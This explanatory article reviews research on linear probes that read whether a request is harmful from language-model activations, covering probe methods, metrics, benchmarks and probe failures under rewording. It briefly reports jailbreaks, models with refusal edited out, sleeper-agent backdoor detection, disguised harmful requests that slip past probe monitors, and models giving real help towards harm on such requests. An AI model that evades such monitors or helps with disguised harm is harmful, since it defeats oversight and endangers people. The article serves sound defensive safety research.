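# Linear separability of harmful and benign requests inside language models, and how it changes with model size

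## How a request's harmfulness can be read from a model's activations

Companies train chat assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon, and to answer the rest. The usual check on this training is to send the model requests and read its replies. But replies are indirect evidence. A model may refuse a harmless question because it contains the word "kill", or answer a dangerous one after the user rewords it. Researchers therefore also examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a request. A very simple classifier given only these numbers can often tell harmful requests from harmless ones, sometimes even when the model goes on to answer the harmful request.

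This finding raises three questions. Does the classifier respond to the harm a request would do, or only to a sensitive topic and alarming words? Do harmful and harmless requests separate more cleanly inside large models than inside small ones? Why would a model comply with a request that its own activations mark as harmful? The last question matters in practice. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, points out that a model that fails to detect the harm needs a different fix from one that detects it but fails to refuse, and that outputs alone do not show which problem a model has.

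### From the request to the first token of the answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Key Concepts*, from the documentation for Alibaba's open Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". English text has three or four characters per token. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, it picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

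Before a model receives a request such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a running program, software wraps it in a chat template. The template adds a marker before the request to open the user's turn, a marker after it to close that turn, and then a short header to open the assistant's turn. Without that header, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which makes a widely used software library for open models. Templates vary, even between chat models trained from the same original model.

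Each token now becomes a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what was already there, so that the vector after layer ℓ is a running sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write it, with normalisation steps left out, as

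h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the vector that stands for the token at the start. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state. A hidden state has 896 numbers in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, and the usual measure of a model's size). It has 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, with eight billion parameters. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into probabilities for the next one, and so into the first token of an answer or a refusal.

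Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, which makes two positions especially interesting. At the request's last token, the hidden state can reflect the whole request but none of the template that follows. At the template's last token, the model predicts the first token of its answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, observed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing, one of several signs that recognising harm and refusing it are partly separate processes. Other researchers combine positions. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages the hidden states of the last eight tokens, while Llorente-Saguer's main method takes the largest value of each coordinate across the request's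 tokens. Because a request has no single hidden state, researchers have to choose which layer and which position or positions to use.

Only chat models use the template. A base model is trained to continue text from a very large body of writing. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that its developer has trained further on instructions and good responses, usually including training in what to refuse. "Fine-tuning" covers any such further training, but "a fine-tuned model" here mostly means one that someone has trained again after release on their own data, whether or not they meant to weaken its refusals. Experiments that compare base models with models trained from them generally give every model the request without the template, so that all of them receive the same tokens.

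### A linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier that takes one hidden state x and computes a score

score = w·x + b.

Here w is a list of weights, one for each coordinate of x, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. Training finds the w and b that best predict the labels of example requests, and it leaves the language model unchanged.

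Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose that training has produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1, and that four requests have these invented hidden states:

| Request | Label | x | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I poison my neighbour's dog? | harmful | (4, 3) | 8 − 3 − 1 = 4 |
| How do I get into a stranger's flat at night? | harmful | (2, 1) | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 |
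| How do I get into my flat without my key? | harmless | (1, 2) | 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 |
| How do I treat a dog that has eaten poison? | harmless | (3, 7) | 6 − 7 − 1 = −2 |

With a threshold of zero, the probe classifies all four requests correctly. Neither coordinate separates the two classes alone. The first is 4 and 2 for the harmful requests and 1 and 3 for the harmless ones, and the second overlaps as well. The weighted sum separates them because the two classes lie on opposite sides of a straight line. With three coordinates the line becomes a plane, and with 4,096 it becomes a flat boundary that works in the same way. The score depends only on where x lies along the direction w, so moving a hidden state at right angles to w doesn't change its score.

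A probe's perfect accuracy on its training examples means very little. Tsatsos trained probes on 450 requests, and with 450 points in 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can fit almost any labelling, including a random one. Linear separability is therefore informative only when measured on requests that were not used to train the probe. Tsatsos held out entire types of request, together with their harmful counterparts, so that the alarming words in the test requests did not appear in the training data. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, in which researchers train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first.

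### Where the labelled requests come from

Most of the experiments draw on a handful of public collections.

- AdvBench has 520 direct harmful instructions.
- *HarmBench* (2024) is a benchmark for attacks on chat models and defences against them, launched with tests of 18 attack methods on 33 models. Probe studies often borrow its 200 "standard" behaviours. Its topics include cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological harm, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026).
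- Alpaca supplies ordinary harmless instructions, such as a request for three tips for staying healthy. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used 52,000 demonstrations of this kind to train a model to follow instructions.
- XSTest has 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe and 200 unsafe contrasts. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 25 safe prompts for each of ten types, among them figures of speech, video games and historical events, and made small edits to turn them into harmful ones: "kill a Python process" became "kill a person".
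- OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts that models are likely to refuse, a hard subset of about 1,000, and some 600 toxic prompts. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, had one language model invent toxic prompts and rewrite each into five harmless ones, then kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe.

The difficulty of the test depends on which harmless requests are used. Alpaca instructions are easy negatives because they differ from AdvBench instructions in topic, vocabulary and punctuation. Every AdvBench instruction ends in a full stop and almost no Alpaca instruction does, and Llorente-Saguer found that a classifier that uses only the final punctuation mark separates the two sets almost perfectly. XSTest and OR-Bench provide hard negatives, which sound harmful or share the topic of harmful requests. A safe XSTest prompt and its unsafe contrast form a matched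 pair with most of their words in common.

In these experiments, a request counts as harmful if a benchmark's makers, or the models they used, judged it harmful. Cui and colleagues checked their panel of models against expert labels and found that it labelled 16% of toxic prompts safe. Because toxic prompts were rare to begin with, they estimate that under 2% of the finished harmless set is mislabelled. The error rate may be higher in the hard subset, which consists of prompts that several of the strongest models refused, because some of those refusals could have been correct.

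### Ranking, thresholds and false alarms

Probes are most often measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. The four requests above make four harmful–harmless pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in every pair, so the AUROC is 1. If the stranger's flat had scored −1.5 instead of 2, one pair would be in the wrong order and the AUROC would be 0.75. Some studies report the probe error, 1 minus the AUROC, which makes differences near the top of the scale easier to see. For example, an improvement in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the error.

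AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a probe needs one to flag requests. Suppose the same four requests are reworded to be longer and politer, and this lowers every score by 5. The harmful requests now score −1 and −3, and the harmless ones −6 and −7. The ranking is still perfect, so the AUROC is still 1, but a probe with a threshold of zero misses both harmful requests. A threshold of −4 would catch both with no false alarms, but choosing it would require labelled examples of the new wording.

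Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but on OR-Bench the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts, depending on the model, because these prompts scored lower than the unsafe ones in XSTest. The scores were also less reliable at ranking toxic prompts above benign ones on OR-Bench, so a better threshold would have recovered only part of the loss in performance.

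At a given threshold, a probe's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful requests that score above the threshold, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Since most people who use a chat assistant ask for nothing harmful, even a small FPR produces many false alarms. If 100 requests in 100,000 are harmful, a probe that catches 80 of them at an FPR of 1% also flags 999 harmless ones. The stricter measure "TPR at 1% FPR" therefore sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of harmless requests, and gives the share of harmful requests it catches at that threshold.

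A probe can have a high AUROC but a low TPR at 1% FPR. If 5% of harmless requests outscore 70% of the harmful ones, and all other pairs are in the right order, only 3.5% of pairs are wrong. The AUROC is then 0.965, but at 1% FPR the probe catches just 30% of harmful requests. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with nine billion parameters, had a similar result in Llorente-Saguer's tests, with an AUROC of 0.94 and a TPR of 0.30. Llorente-Saguer also read the last token in four small instruction-tuned models, with and without the chat template. Adding the template raised the average AUROC only from 0.972 to 0.993, but it raised the TPR at 1% FPR from 0.693 to 0.908. These TPR figures are less precise than three decimals suggest, because the evaluation had 750 harmless requests, so the 1% threshold depends on only seven or eight of them.

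### Decodable and used

A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can predict whether a request is harmful from the model's hidden states. It does not show whether the model uses that information when it chooses its answer. Barez and colleagues note that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe can succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the property of interest. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the method, also distinguishes between how extractable a property is and whether the model uses it.

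*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes an experiment in which a property was distributed through the data at random, making it useless for the task the model had to learn. A probe could still recover the property from the trained model well above chance, so a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information. The paper also suggests that models with less capacity are less prone to pick up irrelevant information. This complicates comparisons across sizes, because a larger model might separate harmful from harmless requests more cleanly without relying on the difference any more than a small one does.

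To find out what a model uses, researchers have to intervene. One method, amnesic probing, deletes the part of the hidden state that the probe reads:

x̃ = x − (x·w / ‖w‖²) w.

In the invented example, the request about the neighbour's dog has x = (4, 3), so x·w = 5 and ‖w‖² = 5, and the deletion leaves (2, 4). That vector scores −1, as does every other request after the same operation, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. The model then continues its computation from the altered hidden states. If it begins to answer requests it used to refuse, the deleted information probably contributed to the refusals, provided the deletion did not damage something else. If nothing changes, the result is inconclusive, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Researchers can also add a direction to the hidden states (steering), or copy the relevant part of the hidden states from one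 request into another (activation patching), and observe how the answer changes.

If a detector only has to raise an alarm, it may be enough that the signal can be decoded from the model's activations. Barez and colleagues cite work at Anthropic on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in the input. A linear detector identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, but this did not establish what role, if any, the direction it read played in the misbehaviour.

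## How a harmfulness direction is found, and why different methods find different ones

The weights w of a linear probe define a direction in activation space along which the probe's score rises. If the probe separates harmful from harmless requests, w is a harmfulness direction. To find one, researchers collect harmful and harmless requests, choose a token position and a layer to read activations from, fit w, and test it on requests from sources they did not use for fitting. Each of these choices can change the direction they find.

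### Requests, position and layer

Llorente-Saguer followed this procedure in 12 small models, using 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca instructions to fit the direction and another 50 of each to choose the layer. The test set contained more instructions from both collections, plus prompts from three new sources: HarmBench, the safe XSTest prompts, and 100 harmful goals from JailbreakBench, a benchmark for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Llorente-Saguer first removed the final punctuation from every request, because full stops alone would have identified the AdvBench instructions.

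A similar problem can remain at the request's last token, because the hidden state there reflects the token itself as well as what came before. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to base models from 75 separate pretraining runs. In 71 of the 75, the identity of the request's last token explained the harmfulness direction at that position. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had found the same effect with true and false statements. Some statements clustered by their final word ("China", for example) whether or not they were true, so they used the hidden state at the full stop instead. The template's last token also avoids this problem, since it is identical for every request.

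Llorente-Saguer's max-pooling takes the maximum of each coordinate across a request's tokens. If two tokens have hidden states (4, 1) and (2, 5), the pooled vector is (4, 5), which matches neither. Extra tokens can raise these maxima but never lower them, so the pooled vector also depends on the request's length. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) pooled scores instead. It fitted a direction at the last token, scored every token with it, and kept the highest score. This ranked texts less well than using the last token's score alone. A direction fitted at one position may not suit another because class means and spread differ between positions.

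Researchers usually pick the layer with the highest AUROC on validation data. In three of Llorente-Saguer's four model families, the choice hardly mattered because AUROC exceeded 0.92 from the early layers onward. In Qwen2.5, AUROC fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20, and the layer chosen on validation data was 22 of 24. Last-token signals seem to develop later. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last token of harmful prompts barely aligned with the harm direction before about layer 8, after which the alignment rose steadily. Max-pooling probably finds a signal earlier because it can pick up a word that indicates harm at that word's own position, before attention has carried its meaning to the end of the request.

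### Three ways to fit a direction

The simplest method takes the average hidden state of each class and subtracts one from the other:

w = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖,

where μ_H is the mean for harmful requests and μ_N the mean for harmless ones. This is the difference of means. Fisher's linear discriminant also corrects for how the requests vary within each class, which the covariance matrix Σ describes:

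w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_H − μ_N).

If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance Σ, Fisher's direction gives the best possible classifier. When the requests also vary equally in every direction (Σ = σ²I), the difference of means points in the same direction.

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), and chooses the w and b that make the training labels most probable. When a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly, the direction of w approaches the perpendicular to the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends only on the training examples nearest to it.

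The three methods give three different directions for the four invented requests above. The lengths of the vectors don't affect the ranking.

| Method | w | Harmful scores | Harmless scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, −2.5) | −3.5, −0.5 | −4, −14.5 |
| Fisher's discriminant | (32, −17) | 77, 47 | −2, −23 |
| Logistic regression (limit) | (1, −1) | 1, 1 | −1, −4 |

All three directions rank the requests perfectly, although the first two are 40° apart. Within each class, the second coordinate rises with the first. The difference of means doesn't account for this and leaves only a narrow gap between −3.5 and −4, while Fisher's discriminant corrects for it.

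The correction is hard to estimate from real hidden states. For hidden states with 896 coordinates, Σ has about 400,000 distinct entries, and an estimate of it from 200 requests has no inverse unless researchers adjust it. The difference of means needs only two averages, and in Llorente-Saguer's tests it stopped improving at about 50 examples per class.

A direction that separates the classes better may describe the feature less accurately. Marks and Tegmark imagine a model in which the direction for truth partly overlaps the direction for an unrelated feature. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction, which cancels the interference from the unrelated feature. The difference of means still matches the truth direction if the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements. In their experiments on Llama 2 models, difference-of-means probes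 generalised as well as other probes, and the difference-of-means directions had more influence on the models' outputs. Unrelated features are hard to balance between harmful and benign requests. For example, a difference of means between AdvBench and Alpaca also includes the datasets' differences in topic and phrasing.

### Results in twelve small models

Llorente-Saguer's best method, Soft-AUC, starts from the difference of means and adjusts w to increase a smoothed count of correctly ordered pairs:

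(1 / n_H n_N) Σ σ(w·(x_i − x_j)),

where i runs over the harmful requests, j over the harmless ones, and σ is the logistic function. The 12 models had 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters and came from four families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3. Each family supplied a base model, an instruction-tuned model and an "abliterated" model, which is an instruction-tuned model whose weights someone has edited to remove its refusal direction.

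With max-pooling, Soft-AUC reached a mean AUROC of 0.982 and a mean TPR at 1% FPR of 0.797, compared with 0.975 and 0.706 for the difference of means. The two directions were only 9° apart on average, but Soft-AUC caught nine more of every hundred harmful requests at 1% FPR. Detection was worse on new sources. With Alpaca as the benign set, the TPR was 0.867 for unseen AdvBench instructions but 0.596 for HarmBench, where AUROC was still 0.961. Two dedicated safety classifiers with seven and eight billion parameters reached TPRs of 0.996 and 0.932 on the same test set.

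Random directions scored between 0.54 and 0.74. These figures are slightly inflated because Llorente-Saguer reversed any score below 0.5, but a score of 0.74 for a random direction still suggests that the two classes differ in many ways.

Removing refusal from the weights made little difference to the probe's performance. The paper's summary reports that AUROC changed by at most 0.003, but the largest change in its individual results is 0.007, in Qwen2.5, where AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.981. The TPR in that model fell from 0.834 to 0.718, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. The signal the probe uses in these models therefore does not depend on the direction that the edit removed.

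An extension to larger Qwen3.5 models used the difference of means. The results for the instruction-tuned versions were:

| Parameters | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.987 | 0.821 |
| 2B | 0.993 | 0.870 |
| 4B | 0.994 | 0.907 |
| 9B | 0.995 | 0.893 |

The probe error falls from 0.013 to 0.005 as model size increases, with most of the drop between the two smallest models. These results come from a single model family, and the true positive rate dips at the largest size.

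Llorente-Saguer also applied each base model's direction, unchanged, to its instruction-tuned version. In three model families, the directions fitted to the two versions were 17° to 39° apart, and this frozen probe lost at most 0.010 AUROC. In Gemma-3, they were 73° apart, and the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.922 and a TPR of 0.175 on the instruction-tuned model, compared with 0.979 and 0.751 for a newly fitted probe. Instruction tuning had moved the direction without destroying the separation, so researchers need to refit a failed frozen probe before concluding that the signal is gone.

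### Two directions 73 degrees apart

An angle of the same size appeared between two directions fitted to the same model. For each of the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction to vectors max-pooled over the request's tokens and another to vectors at the template's last token. Both used the same layer and the same formatted requests, yet the directions were 73° apart on average. Each direction still separated harmful from benign requests when applied to the other's vectors. The max-pooled direction had a mean AUROC of 0.983 on the last-token vectors, and the last-token direction had a mean AUROC of 0.940 on the max-pooled vectors.

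Two perpendicular directions can each separate harmful from harmless requests if the two classes differ along both. For example, if harmful requests have high values on two coordinates and harmless requests have low values on both, either coordinate alone is enough to tell them apart.

Directions 73° apart are also more similar than the angle suggests. Suppose the class means are 10 units apart and the requests in each class vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A direction at 73° to the line between the means still separates them by 10 × cos 73° = 2.9 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(2.9/√2), or about 0.98, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a space with a thousand dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to 90° apart. Random directions averaged 88° from the difference of means in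 these models, so two directions 73° apart are much more similar than chance would produce.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) suggests why the two readings differ. The paper inserted single harm-related words into prompts and measured how the hidden states changed. At the inserted word's own token, 70–88% of the change was specific to that word, and this part barely predicted refusal. By the end of the template, a component shared across harm words and associated with refusal dominated. Max-pooling may therefore pick up the effects of particular words, while the last token may hold something closer to a combined result.

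### Removing a direction and refitting the probe

Llorente-Saguer tested how much of the signal lay along each direction by projecting the difference of means out of the vectors and fitting a new Soft-AUC direction to what remained. With max-pooling over unformatted requests, mean AUROC in the four instruction-tuned models fell from 0.987 to 0.598, and both Qwen models fell close to chance. At the template's last token, the mean fell from 0.993 to 0.780. But projecting the last-token direction out of the max-pooled vectors changed AUROC by no more than 0.020. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the signal is concentrated along one direction, which depends on how the vectors are extracted.

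These drops are weaker evidence of concentration than they seem. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from representations, proves that when two classes have the same mean, no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. Projecting out the difference of means makes the two means equal on the fitting data, so a logistic probe refitted on that data must fail, even if the signal was spread across many directions.

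Soft-AUC has a different objective and can do somewhat better. If the harmful requests score 1, 1, 1 and −3 and every harmless one scores 0, the means are equal but the AUROC is 0.75. But its search is unreliable here because it starts from the difference of means, which the projection has reduced almost to zero. For Llama-3.2-1B at the template's last token, the paper reports 0.813 in one place and 0.601 in another for what appears to be the same operation.

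This also explains an apparently contrary result in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) removed their probes' learned weights from the hidden states and trained new probes, whose mean accuracy was 0.87, down from 0.90. A probe's learned weights need not match the difference of means, so removing them can leave the two means different. In the invented example, after (2, −1) is removed, the means along the perpendicular direction (1, 2) are still 7 for the harmful requests and 11 for the harmless ones.

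### One harmfulness direction or several

Shah and colleagues wanted to know whether different kinds of harm share a direction. They trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each subcategory in a set of harmful questions, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They read the output of the attention part of each layer, and each probe used 10 harmful prompts and 10 from Alpaca. They then put the 55 weight vectors into a matrix, computed its singular values σ_k, and found the smallest number of components K that accounts for 95% of the total:

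(σ_1² + … + σ_K²) / (σ_1² + … + σ_55²) ≥ 0.95.

In every layer but one, K was 1. If the weight vectors are equally long, they typically lie about 13° from a common direction.

That common direction may not represent harm, because every probe contrasted its subcategory with Alpaca, and all 55 could have learned what distinguishes Alpaca. The probes for weapons and for data theft both gave high scores to "Talal", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the". When Shah and colleagues grouped the weight vectors by similarity, the groups matched the dataset's harm categories no better than chance. Mean accuracy fell to 0.65 when the probes had to distinguish HarmBench from school mathematics problems. Subtracting the direction from Llama's hidden states did change the model's behaviour, reducing the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 94% to 50%. In Qwen2-7B, the attack always succeeded, with or without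 the subtraction.

Matched pairs remove much of this ambiguity. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, paired a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation with the same request about heirloom tomatoes. They built 100 pairs for each of 11 categories and another 100 from all categories together. The mixed set gave a general harm vector v_g, and each category gave its own vector v_c, both by difference of means at the request's last token. Subtracting the general part leaves a category residual:

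ṽ_c = v_c − (v_c·v̂_g) v̂_g,

where v̂_g is v_g scaled to length 1.

Park and colleagues added the residual while asking three models with seven to nine billion parameters whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. If the residual contained only the topic, adding it should not make the instruction seem harmful. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of "harmful" answers by 60.6 percentage points. About half of the categories had little or no effect at the same strength, so disturbing the hidden states does not by itself explain the result. The categories also ranked similarly by effect across models, with correlations from 0.89 to 0.97.

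These results suggest that harmfulness directions share a component, with additional components for some kinds of harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also found that harmfulness directions may vary between risk categories. However, Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one, so their vectors may mix harmfulness with refusal.

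Even a single kind of harm may not have a single direction. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that a probe using every coordinate detected self-harm well in a Gemma model, even though the two classes were not far apart along the difference-of-means direction. The paper infers that the signal is spread across many dimensions.

### From a direction to the model's computation

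As with any probe, a direction that separates unseen requests shows only that harm, or something correlated with harm in those datasets, can be decoded from the chosen vectors. Directions found from max-pooled vectors are the least connected to the model's processing, because no later layer receives the max-pooled vector.

Steering experiments such as those of Park and colleagues provide better evidence of what the model uses, because they change its answers. Park and colleagues added a category residual at a single layer, where it was perpendicular to the general harm vector by construction. In later layers, the hidden state still moved towards the general harm vector, usually by more than it did when they added random perpendicular directions. The layers in between had partly turned one direction into the other. Two directions that are perpendicular at one layer may therefore still be part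 of the same computation, and a direction that researchers delete at one layer can reappear in a later one.

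## Whether probes read harmful intent or only a sensitive topic and its wording

A probe that separates AdvBench from Alpaca could be responding to the harmful requests' shared form, alarming words, sensitive topics or harmful intent. A high AUROC does not show which of these the probe uses.

### Four features that usually occur together

Each of these invented requests has one of the four features and largely lacks the others.

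| Request | Feature |
|---|---|
| Write a tutorial on how to bake a loaf of bread | Form of a typical harmful instruction |
| How do I kill a frozen program? | Alarming word |
| How do nurses look after someone who has taken too many sleeping pills? | Sensitive topic |
| What can I stir into my flatmate's tea so that she sleeps through my party? | Harmful intent |

A probe that detects only the form of a request will flag the one about bread. If it detects only alarming words, it will flag the one about the frozen program, and if it detects topic, it will flag the one involving nurses. The question about the flatmate uses everyday words about tea and sleep, so a probe probably has to detect intent to flag it. "Intent" here means the purpose expressed in the request, because the model has no access to the user's private plans.

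### Accuracy on unseen collections

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes mostly detect a request's form and alarming words. They trained probes on the last token's hidden state in chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the datasets used in training. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, was 84% to 100% accurate on the same task, and usually above 95%. A classifier can do well on this task from wording alone, so the probes' accuracy is weak evidence about what the hidden states contain.

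They then changed the collections, training the probes on Alpaca paired with one of two sets of harmful prompts, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested the probes on two other harmful sets, HarmBench and AdvBench, and on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions. The probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of Dolly as harmless, but they flagged at most 43% of AdvBench and 31% of HarmBench, and in one case none of HarmBench.

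Each of these test sets contains only one class, so accuracy is the share of requests on the correct side of the threshold. Low accuracy on HarmBench could therefore mean that the probe no longer ranks harmful requests above benign ones, or only that the scores have dropped below the old threshold.

Combining the results for Dolly and HarmBench narrows this down. Suppose a probe flags a share f of harmless requests and a share t of harmful ones. Whenever it flags the harmful request of a pair and passes the harmless one, the pair is certainly in the right order, which accounts for t(1 − f) of all pairs. Whenever it does the reverse, the order is certainly wrong, which accounts for f(1 − t). The order of the remaining pairs is unknown, so

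t(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t).

Three of the published results give these ranges:

| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly flagged | HarmBench flagged | Possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 0.13–0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 0.25–0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2% | 2.5% | 0.02–0.95 |

The ranking was therefore imperfect, and a better threshold could not have fixed every error. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. Detection at a strict threshold was certainly poor, because every probe flagged at least 4.8% of Dolly, and a threshold that flagged only 1% of it would have caught no more of HarmBench than the original threshold did. But the ranges are too wide to show that the ranking failed completely, and a different probe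 might have found a better direction in the same hidden states.

A likely explanation is that the probe learned to separate questions from instructions. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas AdvBench, HarmBench and Alpaca consist mainly of instructions. Such a probe would do very well in training but classify most of AdvBench and HarmBench as harmless.

Studies that report AUROC on unseen datasets usually find a smaller loss. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, tested near-perfect probes on harmful and ordinary requests from new sources and found an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96. It fell to between 0.67 and 0.93 when the harmless requests came from the hard subset of OR-Bench. A probe's ranking of requests holds up better than its threshold when the source changes, but the ranking gets worse when the harmless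 requests sound harmful.

### From "bomb" to "bread"

To test the effect of form directly, Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful requests with innocent ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify these requests as benign, but probes trained on the originals flagged between 63% and 92% of them as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as benign.

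Form alone can evidently be enough for the probe to flag a request. Every training request with AdvBench's form was harmful, so training didn't penalize the probe for using that form. The experiment doesn't show that the probe relies only on form, because the cleaned requests again make up a one-class test set. If the originals scored 10, the cleaned versions 5 and ordinary instructions −5, a threshold of zero would flag every cleaned request, even though the probe scored each one below its original. An AUROC for originals against cleaned versions would show whether the probe relies on anything besides form.

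Probes may also rely on request length. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), prompt length alone came within 2.5 points of a probe's AUROC on a Mistral model. But length does not explain every probe's success. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* compared 202 harmful requests with 202 harmless ones of the same word counts, and its probes still had an AUROC of at least 0.999.

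Alarming words also cause false alarms. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as the one about killing a Python process. Probes can do better when their training data includes harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes that Tsatsos trained on XSTest had an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931 on types of request that were not in the training data, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. On OR-Bench the advantage was smaller, with 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes and 0.640 for the text classifier. The probes were detecting more than individual words, but they still flagged 29% to 42% of the hard harmless prompts in OR-Bench.

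### The same topic with a different purpose

XSTest's safe prompts often use an alarming word to ask about a harmless topic. Separating topic from intent requires pairs of prompts that keep the same topic but change the purpose, which Schwarz (2026) built in *The Entanglement Wall*. An invented example is a request to point out which sentences in a phishing email would fool the staff "so that I can warn them", paired with the same request "so that I can add more of them".

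A language model wrote both requests in each pair together, and Schwarz then curated the results. The harmful request was disguised, with no openly dangerous wording. In a subset of 70 of the 163 pairs, Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, labelled the disguised request unsafe and its benign twin safe. Three models also answered the requests in this subset. Between 26% and 61% of their answers to the disguised requests gave real help towards harm, compared with at most 1.4% for the benign twins.

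Schwarz then fitted a difference-of-means direction on separate harmful and harmless collections, following Llorente-Saguer's method, and applied it unchanged to the pairs.

| AUROC on | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New requests from the separate collections | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| 70 pairs selected with Llama Guard | 0.656 | 0.692 | 0.819 |
| All 163 pairs | 0.590 | 0.605 | 0.690 |

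Later work cites this study as Schwarz (2026). *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reports Schwarz's result as a fall to 0.59–0.69 on same-topic twins, which matches the figures for all 163 pairs.

A threshold that caught 95% of the disguised requests also flagged 79% to 92% of their harmless counterparts. Schwarz concludes that these probes are useful for detecting broad risk, such as when a request involves phishing or explosives, but can't determine on their own whether the context makes the request harmful.

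The probes did respond to purpose to some extent. AUROC compares each harmful request with every harmless one, including those on other topics. When Schwarz compared each harmful request only with its harmless twin, the harmful one scored higher in 66% of pairs for Llama, 72% for Mistral and 85% for Qwen. This pattern arises because topic largely sets the score and purpose shifts it slightly. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests about explosives score 9 and 8, and those about gossip score 3 and 2. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but the harmless request about explosives outscores the harmful one about gossip, so the AUROC is only 0.75.

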